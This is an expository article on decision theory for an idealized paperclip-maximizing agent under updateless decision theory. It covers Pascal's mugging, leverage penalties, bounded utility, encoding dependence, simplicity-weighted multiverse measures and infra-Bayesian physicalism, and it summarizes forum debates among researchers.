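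Agreement that a is better than b is not enough to make the agent's trade-offs sensible once taking a means giving something up. With only the first ten theories, D is about 2.4 million, and the most likely theory contributes 0.5 of that. The agent would therefore give up two million units for certain to take a instead of b, even though a is better by only one unit under the theory it considers most likely.

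### The leverage penalty

Another reply is to assign a lower probability to any theory that puts the agent in a position to affect enormous numbers. The economist Robin Hanson justified this by suggesting that few people can decide the fate of N people, so a randomly chosen person has roughly a 1/N chance of being one who does. Yudkowsky, who calls the adjustment a leverage penalty, allows ten people to share the responsibility and each person's fate to depend on ten such decisions, which raises the maximum chance to 100/N. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* describes such a prior, which gives someone about a 1 in 10^n chance of being able to affect 10^n people.

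The penalty cancels the size of the stakes, so adding more paperclips no longer gives a theory more influence over the choice. In the warehouse example, the penalty divides the weight of the 500-bit theory by 10^999,000. The theory then contributes only 3 × 10^−151 paperclips, so the agent takes the certain paperclip.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a character who applies the penalty strictly. The character refuses the stranger's offer to save a googolplex lives, even after the stranger tears open the sky. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about a googol bits of evidence, more than anyone's senses can provide. The character's neurons would always be more likely to have rearranged themselves by chance and produced a false experience. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The character rejects them too,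 because they would let humanity's descendants create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today too much influence.

The penalty is harmless for numbers that fit into the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 10^11 humans who have lived so far are responsible for a future of about 10^80 centuries of life. He estimates that the penalty gives this a prior probability of around 10^−68. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes deliver about a megabit per second.

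Yudkowsky also thinks the character can behave better without giving up the penalty. Suppose the torn sky is 10^20 times more likely if the stranger is honest. Seeing it raises the probability that the stranger will save N people from 1/N to only 10^20/N, so the character remains certain that it won't happen. But the expected number of people saved is now 10^20, so the character should pay. The importance of the offer depends on the strength of the evidence, not on N. Yudkowsky finds it odd to act on a claim while being sure that it is false, but he knows of no better candidate for a prior than one that penalises both leverage and description length.

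This argument applies less clearly to a paperclip maximizer. Any of N people might have been the one who decides, but paperclips never decide anything, so the agent has no reason to regard itself as a random draw from them. Yudkowsky's more general version replaces people with nodes in a network of causes and effects. A randomly selected node has at most a 100/N chance of being in a unique position to affect N others, whatever those others are. This version covers paperclips, but it requires a probability for each place within a world, and the UDT formula has weights only for whole programs.

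UDT also allows enormous stakes without leverage. Suppose a theory describes 10^(10^6) ordinary workshops, all of which run the agent's algorithm and make one paperclip if it returns "bend". No workshop affects more than one paperclip, so the penalty doesn't apply, yet one choice determines what all of them do. A participant in a discussion of unbounded utility made the same point about people: if one person's decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 others, there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people in normal situations, making correlated decisions about sandwiches. In the workshop case, "bend" is the better choice under the huge theory, as it would be under an ordinary one. But a slightly longer theory might contain vastly more workshops in which "bend" jams the machine, and that theory would then dominate the decision.

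The same participant thought that universes with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants were perhaps 2^1000 times less likely than ours. It would be very surprising if everyone had to consider them 3↑↑↑3 times less likely. A penalty on an agent's influence doesn't require such a low probability, but an agent whose choices are correlated with everyone else's would need it.

In 2007, Yudkowsky also considered penalizing programs that need a lot of time or memory. Dividing each program's weight by its running time would stop the stranger, but he worried that such an agent should also believe that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computation. If a program for a backdrop is 100 bits longer than one for real galaxies but needs only 10^80 steps instead of 10^120, it gets about 8 billion times as much weight. A paperclip maximizer with this prior would have little reason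 to travel to other galaxies for iron.

### Ignoring small probabilities

People often deal with the stranger by treating anything below some threshold of probability as impossible. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry objects that whether a risk falls below the threshold can depend on how someone describes it. Suppose the agent ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the warehouse burns down within the next 1,000 days. The agent will consider buying a fire extinguisher if it treats the fire as one event. If it considers each day separately, a fire on any given day has a 1 in 100 million chance, so the agent ignores the risk every day.

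Complete worlds make this worse because they are the most detailed descriptions possible. If the future includes 1,000 fair coin flips, no complete world can have a probability above 2^−1,000. An agent that ignored any world with a probability below 2^−600 would ignore all of them. A UDT agent also uses its prior weights, so if the shortest program for our universe takes 1,000 bits, the same threshold would make it ignore our universe but keep the 500-bit theory with its 10^(10^6) paperclips.

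Even if the designer settled on one way of describing theories, the agent's choice would depend mostly on the theories that only just pass the threshold. Suppose choosing a over b gains 10^1000 paperclips under a 500-bit theory, loses 10^2000 under a 501-bit theory and gains 10^3000 under a 502-bit theory. An agent that ignores theories longer than 500 bits takes a. With a 501-bit limit it takes b, and with a 502-bit limit it takes a again. The designer's arbitrary choice of threshold now determines what the agent does, as the weights did before.

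### Large worlds under bounded utility

Kosoy gives the mugging as a reason to require bounded utility. If utility always lies between 0 and 1, a theory with a weight of 2^−500 can't change D by more than 2^−500, no matter how many paperclips it describes. Bounding utility prevents the mugging, but it can make small worlds dominate instead.

Suppose an agent's utility is U = 1 − 1/X, where X is the number of paperclips plus one, so an empty world has a utility of 0. The agent is almost certain that the world already holds 10^30 paperclips, in which case making another million would raise U by about 10^6/10^60, or 10^−54. But there is a one-in-a-million chance that the world is empty and that a different action would make its first paperclip. This would raise U from 0 to 1/2, so the expected gain is 5 × 10^−7. The agent therefore gives up the million paperclips it could almost certainly make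 and acts as if the world were empty. It would do the same if the empty world had a probability of only 10^−53.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post made this argument about cheesecakes. Several theories in physics and philosophy suggest that reality is extremely large, perhaps infinite. If one of them is right, an agent with this utility function can do little to increase its utility, so it will base its choices on improbable theories in which almost no cheesecakes exist yet.

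The designer can postpone the problem by using U = N/(N + S), where N is the number of paperclips and S sets roughly how many there must be before more add little utility. U = 1 − 1/X is the case S = 1. The table shows how much three actions add to expected utility: making a million paperclips in the likely world, which already has 10^30; making the first paperclip in the one-in-a-million empty world; and adding 10^999,000 paperclips under the 500-bit theory.

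| Scale S | Likely world | Empty world | 500-bit theory | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−54 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 × 10^−1,001,151 | Empty world |
| 10^40 | 10^−34 | 10^−46 | 3 × 10^−1,001,111 | Likely world |
| 10^(10^6) | 10^−999,994 | 10^−1,000,006 | 8 × 10^−1,152 | 500-bit theory |

So a bounded utility function can give sensible results if its scale is well above the number of paperclips in the likely worlds and far below the number in the strange ones. A designer who knew the size of the universe could choose such a scale. But the ideal agent's utility function has to be fixed before anyone knows the physics. If the universe turned out to hold 10^60 paperclips already, a scale of 10^40 would again let the empty world dominate. A bound can also be too high to make any practical difference, as in the last row.

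Kosoy's glider maximizer has bounded utility but avoids this form of saturation. At any given step, a glider adds the same amount whether it is the only one or one of a thousand. The agent also ignores gliders outside its light cone, so a vast universe beyond its reach doesn't make its own gliders less valuable. Avoiding saturation this way limits what the goal can refer to.

The forum participant who mentioned the sandwiches thought that the value of a universe might hardly depend on its size, but that doubling the happiness within a given universe would still be almost twice as good. For paperclips, the agent's utility could be the fraction of all iron that it has turned into paperclips. Adding one part in 10^1000 to a huge world then changes utility by at most 10^−1000, and utility doesn't saturate just because the world is large. But the agent cares less about each paperclip in a larger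 world, which the participant accepted for individual lives. It could also increase its utility by destroying unused iron, and we wouldn't call that wanting paperclips.

### The choice of encoding

Bounded utility removes unlimited stakes, but the agent's choices still depend on the weights of histories. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, these weights depend partly on the encoding f, though Kosoy argues that this dependence is marginal. As with programming languages, if K bits are enough to translate between two encodings, switching from one to the other changes a history's weight by a factor of at most about 2^K.

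The critic who questioned the glider construction found this plausible but replied that 2^K is a pretty large factor. If K is 20, it is more than a million. Suppose an agent can put either a million gliders on one computer or a single glider on another. Both computers are equally easy to read under the original encoding. An encoding that multiplies the second computer's weight by 2^20 and leaves the first's unchanged makes the agent choose the single glider. Bounded utility doesn't prevent this, since neither option involves much utility.

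Kosoy compared the factor to the difference between two universal machines, which are computers that can run any program. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the programming language in which the agent measures description length. Kosoy added that such differences become negligible once the agent has a lot of evidence.

For predictions, evidence can correct an unfortunate choice of machine. Suppose the choice gives a false theory 2^20 times as much weight as the true one. Each time the false theory gives an observation half the probability that the true one does, its advantage halves, so 20 such observations remove the advantage. The critic noted that people usually accept this factor in Solomonoff's method because a factor of 2^K can cause at most about K errors.

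As the critic pointed out, evidence can't correct the agent's values in the same way. In the example of the two computers, one program computes our universe and reads the first computer, and another computes the same universe and reads the second. Both describe the universe correctly, so no observation can count against either. If the encoding gives the second computer a million times too much weight, no experiment will show the agent the error or the right weight.

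The critic's encoding that forces a silly action shifts the weights in the same way. Take a short rule that prescribes a silly action for every possible input, such as one that makes the agent switch off its own computer whenever its camera shows something red. The agent never knows everything about its world, so the silly action nearly always leads to more gliders in some of the histories that fit its input. The perverse encoding matches those histories with bit sequences that have short programs, and the other histories with sequences that have longer ones. Suppose the histories in which switching off is a mistake originally have 1,000 times the weight of those in which it helps, with the same number of gliders at stake. If the encoding multiplies the weight of the histories in which it helps by 2^20, they become about 1,000 times as heavy as the others, and the agent switches itself off.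 The encoding is still one-to-one, and its description is not much longer than the rule's. The critic expected the trick to fail only in unrealistic cases where the agent knows its world very well.

Kosoy replied that a universal machine of about the same complexity could force the same action. It could, for instance, reserve its shortest programs for worlds that reward the agent for switching itself off, and make every other program start with a hundred extra bits.

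This is a good answer to someone who accepts the Solomonoff measure and objects only to f. A designer who picks a simple encoding without looking for a perverse one is also unlikely to end up with an agent that switches itself off at the sight of red. But the critic's point about evidence applies to the machine too. When the agent weighs two readings of the same universe, no observation can correct a bad choice of machine or encoding. Two simple machines, or two simple encodings, can still differ by 20 bits, enough to reverse the choice between a million gliders and one. Elsewhere in the comments, Kosoy considers the view that only the product of weight and utility has meaning, so that changing the machine amounts to changing the utility function.

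## Must the agent value every mathematical world or only the real one?

Most of the worlds that make expected value infinite, or that decide a choice despite having a tiny weight, are worlds that nobody believes in. One remedy is to have the agent care only about paperclips in the actual world, but this is hard to write into a utility function because a program's execution history doesn't show whether the world it produces is actual. Two programs can produce warehouses that are identical atom for atom, and even if only one warehouse is real, nothing in either history shows which.

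### What observation can rule out

Observation rules out some candidate programs but never leaves only one. After 1,000 days of ordinary physics, the agent still can't exclude the programs in which all iron turns into gold on some later day, and observing day 1,001 can rule out only one of them. Other programs differ from each other only in regions from which no signal will ever reach the agent.

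A UDT agent doesn't discard the programs that its observations contradict, but they affect its choice only if something in them responds to what it would do after those observations, as the predictor does in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent sees a red light. World A, with weight 1/2, has a green light, and worlds B and C, with weights 1/8 and 1/16, have red ones. If nothing in A responds to what the agent would do on seeing red, the agent gives B twice the weight of C, just as it would if it had ruled out A.

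One forum participant considered having the agent value the worlds that evidence supports, such as other branches of the quantum wave function, and ignore those that could never provide evidence of their existence. He saw that the agent would then have to reject some hypotheses with very short descriptions only because they are too big, which goes against weighting worlds by description length.

### What a physical theory lets the agent ignore

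Physicists don't consider every program before they build something. In *The Role of Physics in UDT*, Kosoy, posting as Squark, asks when an updateless agent can do without the full sum too. She considers only the agent's decisions in universes where it has made certain observations, which have led it to a physical theory T. Apart from constant factors, her first attempt is

V(π) ≈ C + E_T[U(x) | π].

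Here π is the agent's policy for those universes, and E_T is an average over the histories x that the theory allows. C is the contribution of every universe in which T is false. It may be large, but the agent treats it as a constant because it assumes that π makes no relevant difference in those universes. The agent still values them, but they don't affect its choice of policy, which is about as close as a UDT agent comes to caring only about the actual world.

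To compute the average, the agent needs a probability for each complete history. Real theories often specify only how one state leads to the next, so the agent must add a cosmology, meaning probabilities for the initial conditions. Kosoy's example of a complete theory is a grid world with fixed rules in which every cell starts in an independent random state.

This first attempt fails because T and U may encode the same world differently. Suppose both describe the Game of Life, but T uses 1 for a live cell and U uses 0. Under U's encoding, T's empty regions are solid blocks of live cells that never die, which breaks the rule that a cell with eight live neighbours dies at the next step. Nearly every cell therefore breaks the rules, and U scores a world full of gliders about as badly as an empty one.

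Kosoy's correction adds up the results of many short programs r that rewrite the theory's histories:

V(π) ≈ C + Σ 2^−|r| · E_T[U(r(x)) | π],

where |r| is the length of r in bits. Suppose a 12-bit program swaps the 0s and 1s, and the rewritten histories are worth 40 under one policy and 25 under another. This program puts the first policy ahead by 15/4,096, or about 0.0037. If the other programs only scramble the gliders, they contribute about the same to both policies, and the agent picks the first.

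The correction assumes that the rewriting programs take little computation to run, so that an agent with limited computing power is about as certain of the rewritten history as of the original. It also assumes that there are enough of these programs to capture most of the ways the policy matters.

Treating C as a constant is the most questionable step. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and the rival universes that contain the agent's observations have a hundredth of the weight of T's universes. Leaving them out then changes the comparison by at most a hundredth of the largest difference T's universes could make. If utility is unbounded, there is no such limit, and a rival theory that predicts 10^(10^6) paperclips can outweigh everything T predicts. The approximation therefore can't explain how an agent avoids Pascal's mugging, because it assumes the agent already does.

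### Three readings of the weights

It is unclear what the weights measure. They could be probabilities, in which case exactly one world is real and each world's weight is the chance that it is the real one.

They could also be amounts of existence, which forum writers call "reality fluid". The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists. Kosoy suggests picturing this multiverse as a universal computer that runs on random input bits, with worlds as its outputs. In this picture, a world whose program is three bits shorter than another's turns up eight times as often and so exists eight times as much.

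Scott Garrabrant, who wrote on LessWrong as Coscott, believes in the multiverse but denies that any part of it exists more than another. He treats the weight on each world as a measure of how much he cares about it. He cares more about what happens in simple worlds, so he acts like someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely.

On this view, only the product of weight and utility has meaning. Suppose world A has weight 1/4, and bending wire makes 100 paperclips there. World B has weight 1/2, and melting the wire makes 30 paperclips there. Neither action does anything in the other world. Bending is worth 100/4 = 25 and melting is worth 30/2 = 15. If we halve A's weight to 1/8 and make each of its paperclips count double, bending is still worth 200/8 = 25, so we can't tell from the agent's choices which pair of numbers it uses.

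We can lower the weight of every world at once and raise its utility to compensate, which can make a bounded utility function unbounded without changing the agent's choices. Suppose world n has weight 2^−n and a utility of at most 1. If we change the weight to 4^−n and multiply the utility by 2^n, their product stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices, but its utility no longer has an upper limit across worlds. The designer therefore only has to keep the sum of these products finite. Kosoy notes that if any bounded utility function is acceptable, the Solomonoff measure determines only how the products behave in the long run.

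The readings can disagree when an agent's values are not a simple sum over worlds. Suppose there are two worlds of equal weight. One policy makes 100 paperclips in the first world and none in the second, and another makes 45 in each. An agent that is linear in paperclips compares 50 with 45 and takes the first policy on any reading. Now suppose the agent values the square root of the number of paperclips that exist. If only one world is real, the first policy has an expected value of 10/2 = 5 and the second has a value of √45, or about 6.7, so the agent takes the second. If both worlds exist, each to degree one half, then 50 paperclips exist under the first policy and 45 under the second, so the agent takes the first. Garrabrant noticed something similar in himself, that he might care more about complex worlds than he would if a single world had been drawn at random, and he attributed this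 to risk aversion.

Reading the weights as probabilities is also awkward when the agent exists in several copies. Suppose its algorithm runs on one physical computer and in nine simulations, and each copy can bet that it is simulated. If the physical copy bets, it loses five paperclips. If each simulated copy wins a paperclip by betting, the bets gain 9 − 5 = 4 paperclips in total. If the nine simulated copies share a single paperclip instead, the bets lose four. Kosoy pointed out that a paperclip maximizer's utility function specifies how to count paperclips but not how to count copies of the agent. The maximizer can choose correctly in both cases without settling whether its chance of being simulated is 9/10.

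### Can caring replace belief?

*I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014) objects that people don't favour simple worlds as heavily as Garrabrant's view requires. If all worlds exist equally, many complicated worlds have looked simple so far, and an observer in a simple-looking world is almost certainly in a complicated one. The observer should still act as if the world is simple, but only if what happens in the truly simple worlds matters enough to outweigh what happens in all the complicated ones.

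A commenter on the post complained that Garrabrant's move can rescue any theory. Suppose someone believes that everything physically possible happens somewhere, and insists that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. If the evidence goes against the teapot, he can say that he cares only about the copies of himself whose solar systems have one. Or suppose two groups of physicists use different measures of simplicity and expect different results from a new collider. If the weights are only values, the experiment can't show that either group was wrong, because the group whose prediction failed can say that it turned out to live in a world it cares less about.

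Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between his view and the teapot believer's. He compared this to morality, where killing is bad from his point of view and would still be bad if he changed his mind. He also denied that he was favouring simple worlds arbitrarily. Nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many worlds, so he used the nearest thing he could find. He divided his concern equally between programs that start with 0 and programs that start with 1, then divided each half equally at the next bit, and so on. He would replace this measure with an objective one if someone proved that one exists.

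The commenter's objection seems right about how to defend a theory of the world. It is less of a problem for someone designing a paperclip maximizer, who has to choose the products of weight and utility, whatever they are called. But that designer can't appeal to evidence to justify the choice.

In a comment on Benya's post, Wei Dai doubted that the Solomonoff measure is the right distribution of care. The measure is appealing for prediction because, even if it isn't the correct prior, its predictions will catch up with those of the correct prior after enough evidence, as long as a program can compute that prior. Dai suggested that something similar holds for caring, because a human brain contains a finite amount of information and so can't distribute its care too differently from the Solomonoff measure.

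The limit is only an upper bound. If a rule for distributing care takes 50 bits to write down and a world has a Solomonoff weight of 2^−200, the rule can give that world a weight of at most about 2^−150. But the rule can give even a very simple world no weight. An agent with Solomonoff weights may therefore look reasonable to people while, as Dai puts it, "using the wrong values". Dai thought that finding the right values would first require a better understanding of what it means for a person to have values.

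### Worlds that no program can compute

The Solomonoff measure gives no weight to a world that no program can produce. In 2015, a commenter on Kosoy's glider post thought that an agent needs a broader measure. He suggested replacing the universal computer with one that can consult an oracle for uncomputable questions, but he didn't know how to cover every mathematical structure.

The argument relied on an imaginary alien artifact that seems to be a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do. Kosoy said that an agent could check the artifact's answers only against proofs, for instance in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the answers always matched the proofs, the simplest explanation would be that the artifact reports whatever ZFC proves. The commenter then supposed that it also gives prompt and plausible answers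 where ZFC proves nothing. Kosoy would then conclude that it uses a stronger theory. The commenter replied that any such theory leaves some programs undecided, so as the artifact keeps answering, the agent should become increasingly confident that it is a true oracle.

Kosoy withdrew her first reply to this and offered a theorem that every testable infinite sequence is computable. A sequence x is testable if some program can read more and more of any infinite sequence and produce estimates that approach 1 if the sequence is x and 0 otherwise.

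She left out the proof, which is short. When the program reads x, its estimates stay above 1/2 from some stage N onwards. For any other sequence, some estimate after stage N falls below 1/2, and the program has read only finitely many bits by then. Another program can therefore find the first n bits of x by elimination. It tries every string of n bits and rules one out once all its continuations have given an estimate below 1/2 after stage N. After finitely many steps, only the first n bits of x are left.

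A true oracle's answers are not computable, so no program can test for them in this sense. If the artifact wrongly reports that a program runs forever, anyone can find the error by running the program until it stops, but no finite run can reveal the error if the artifact wrongly reports that a program stops.

The theorem supports Kosoy's claim that a computable agent can leave oracles out of its hypotheses without losing anything it could have confirmed, but it doesn't show that uncomputable worlds have no value. For example, a world might contain a factory that makes one paperclip for every program that never stops, and an agent with Solomonoff weights ignores that factory by construction. The commenter granted that Kosoy could well be right that only computable things exist, but wanted much better arguments before anyone built that assumption into an AI that might be unable to reason its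 way out of it. Kosoy answered that some loss is inevitable when people transfer control from informal human reasoning to a formal system.

### Why the agent cares about the distant future

The choice of measure also weakens the glider maximizer's time discount, because some programs skip the early steps of a history. If a program starts printing at step s, a glider at step T appears at step T − s of its output. Adding up all the starting steps gives an effective discount of roughly

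d(T) = Σ 2^−K(s) · β^(T−s),

where the sum runs over all starting steps s up to T, and K(s) is the description length of s.

With β = 0.9, the original discount at step 1,000 is about 10^−46. The effective discount is at least 2 × 10^−5, because the simple code for whole numbers used earlier needs 19 bits for 1,000, and the starting steps just before T together count for about ten times as much as T alone. At step 1,000,000, the code needs 39 bits, and the effective discount is still at least 2 × 10^−11.

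A designer can't fix this with a smaller β. With β = 0.5, the original discount at step 1,000 falls to 10^−301, but the effective discount falls only to about 4 × 10^−6. The effective discounts for all steps still add up to a finite total, at most 10 for β = 0.9.

The commenter who wanted a broader measure objected to favouring dates with short descriptions. A rule that gives equal weight to every step from 1,000,000 to 9,999,999 is just as easy to write down, so Dai's limit permits it.

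Kosoy answered by imagining a computer running on random bits, whose output more often begins with segments of history that are easy to locate. The commenter agreed that this would make sense if reality were literally an array of such computers, but asked which universal machine they would be. Kosoy found it easier to answer in terms of Garrabrant's products, where changing the machine amounts to changing the utility function. She added that a computable utility function still can't remove the advantage of easily described places. The function would have to divide by 2^−K(s) to cancel that advantage exactly, and no program can compute K(s) for every s.

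### Would effective agents care about other worlds?

All this assumes that an agent can have preferences over the multiverse. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 forum post, questions that assumption. An updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made earlier. In the strongest version, these are the commitments it would have made before it knew anything about its universe. An agent can normally correct a bad prior with evidence, but an updateless agent keeps acting on it. If it also defers to its early beliefs about mathematics, one mistake in them could lead it to follow a stupid strategy forever.

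Supporters of UDT might answer that such an agent does best across the whole multiverse. According to the post, there is no direct reason to believe in that multiverse, and people have probably mistaken a tool for reasoning about the real universe for something that exists. The post also argues that agents with limited computing power may be unable to form preferences over all of mathematics, and that any that did would lose out locally to agents that care only about our universe. It suggests instead an agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose its future policy, though a newly built agent of this kind would probably have some of the same problems if it could rewrite itself immediately.

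Suppose two factories start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other gives up a little for the sake of other worlds and grows by 9%. After a century, the first is about 2.5 times as large. Such competition is a reason to expect the agents people encounter to be selfish, in the sense of caring only about this universe, but it doesn't show that an ideal agent can't value paperclips elsewhere.

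In the comments, a defender of the multiverse argued that we have to work out how to take it into account, because nobody can confidently rule out that it exists or that we should care about it. He also thought it was simpler than any single universe, because a very short program can run all programs in turn.

The post's writer replied that this saving disappears once the agent has to say where it is. Suppose the shortest program that runs every program is 100 bits long, and the shortest program for our universe is 1,000. The multiverse looks 900 bits simpler, but the agent needs about 1,000 more bits to pick out our universe before it can predict its next camera image. The defender answered that hypotheses containing a multiverse are consistent and not very complicated, and asked how even a superintelligence could exclude them.

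The writer gave about a 33% probability to a multiverse weighted by simplicity, or something similar, and was fairly confident that a superintelligence would see that taking it seriously is a mistake. His reasons were partly empirical. Physicists have no computable theory of everything, and a source of uncomputable bits might look to us like ordinary coin flips. The defender pointed out that nothing we observe looks like an oracle. By the end, the writer said his intuitions had shifted slightly towards the defender's. Neither offered an argument that would reduce the other's probability to nearly zero, which an agent with unbounded utility would need before it could ignore the question.

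### Counting the computations that the world runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's later formalism, offers an intermediate position. It makes the agent's values depend on which computations the world actually runs, whereas in UDT with a list of all programs, every program contributes to the sum. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a program that makes a billion gliders adds nothing if nothing runs it. The 2025 post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* also takes a different view, treating collections of computations as something agents reason about in order to succeed in the real universe.

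As a result, if two computers run the same simulation of a paperclip, the agent counts only one computation. Copies matter only indirectly, for instance when both are part of a larger computation. This suits some goals about minds better than goals about paperclips, since someone who wants paperclips wants the second one as much as the first. To make the number of paperclips matter, the designer would have to make the agent value larger computations, such as one that represents a whole tray and the number of paperclips on it.

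Another researcher thought the formalism was a plausible guess but not yet a solution. It gives consistent answers about which computations a physical system runs, but he couldn't connect them to his own confusions, such as whether a simulation matters more if the computer's wires are twice as thick. Kosoy instead judges such a theory by whether it is mathematically elegant, meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. She thinks explaining people's intuitions brings in too many messy details of psychology.

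She calls it almost unrelated to the problem of unbounded utility, and says that a physicalist agent needs bounded utility for the same reason as an agent outside its world. Ignoring exact copies removes some enormous numbers, such as those from 10^(10^6) identical simulated workshops. But a slightly longer program can give every paperclip its own serial number, so that no two are copies. If the agent thinks the world might run that program and values each paperclip equally, its expected value can still diverge.
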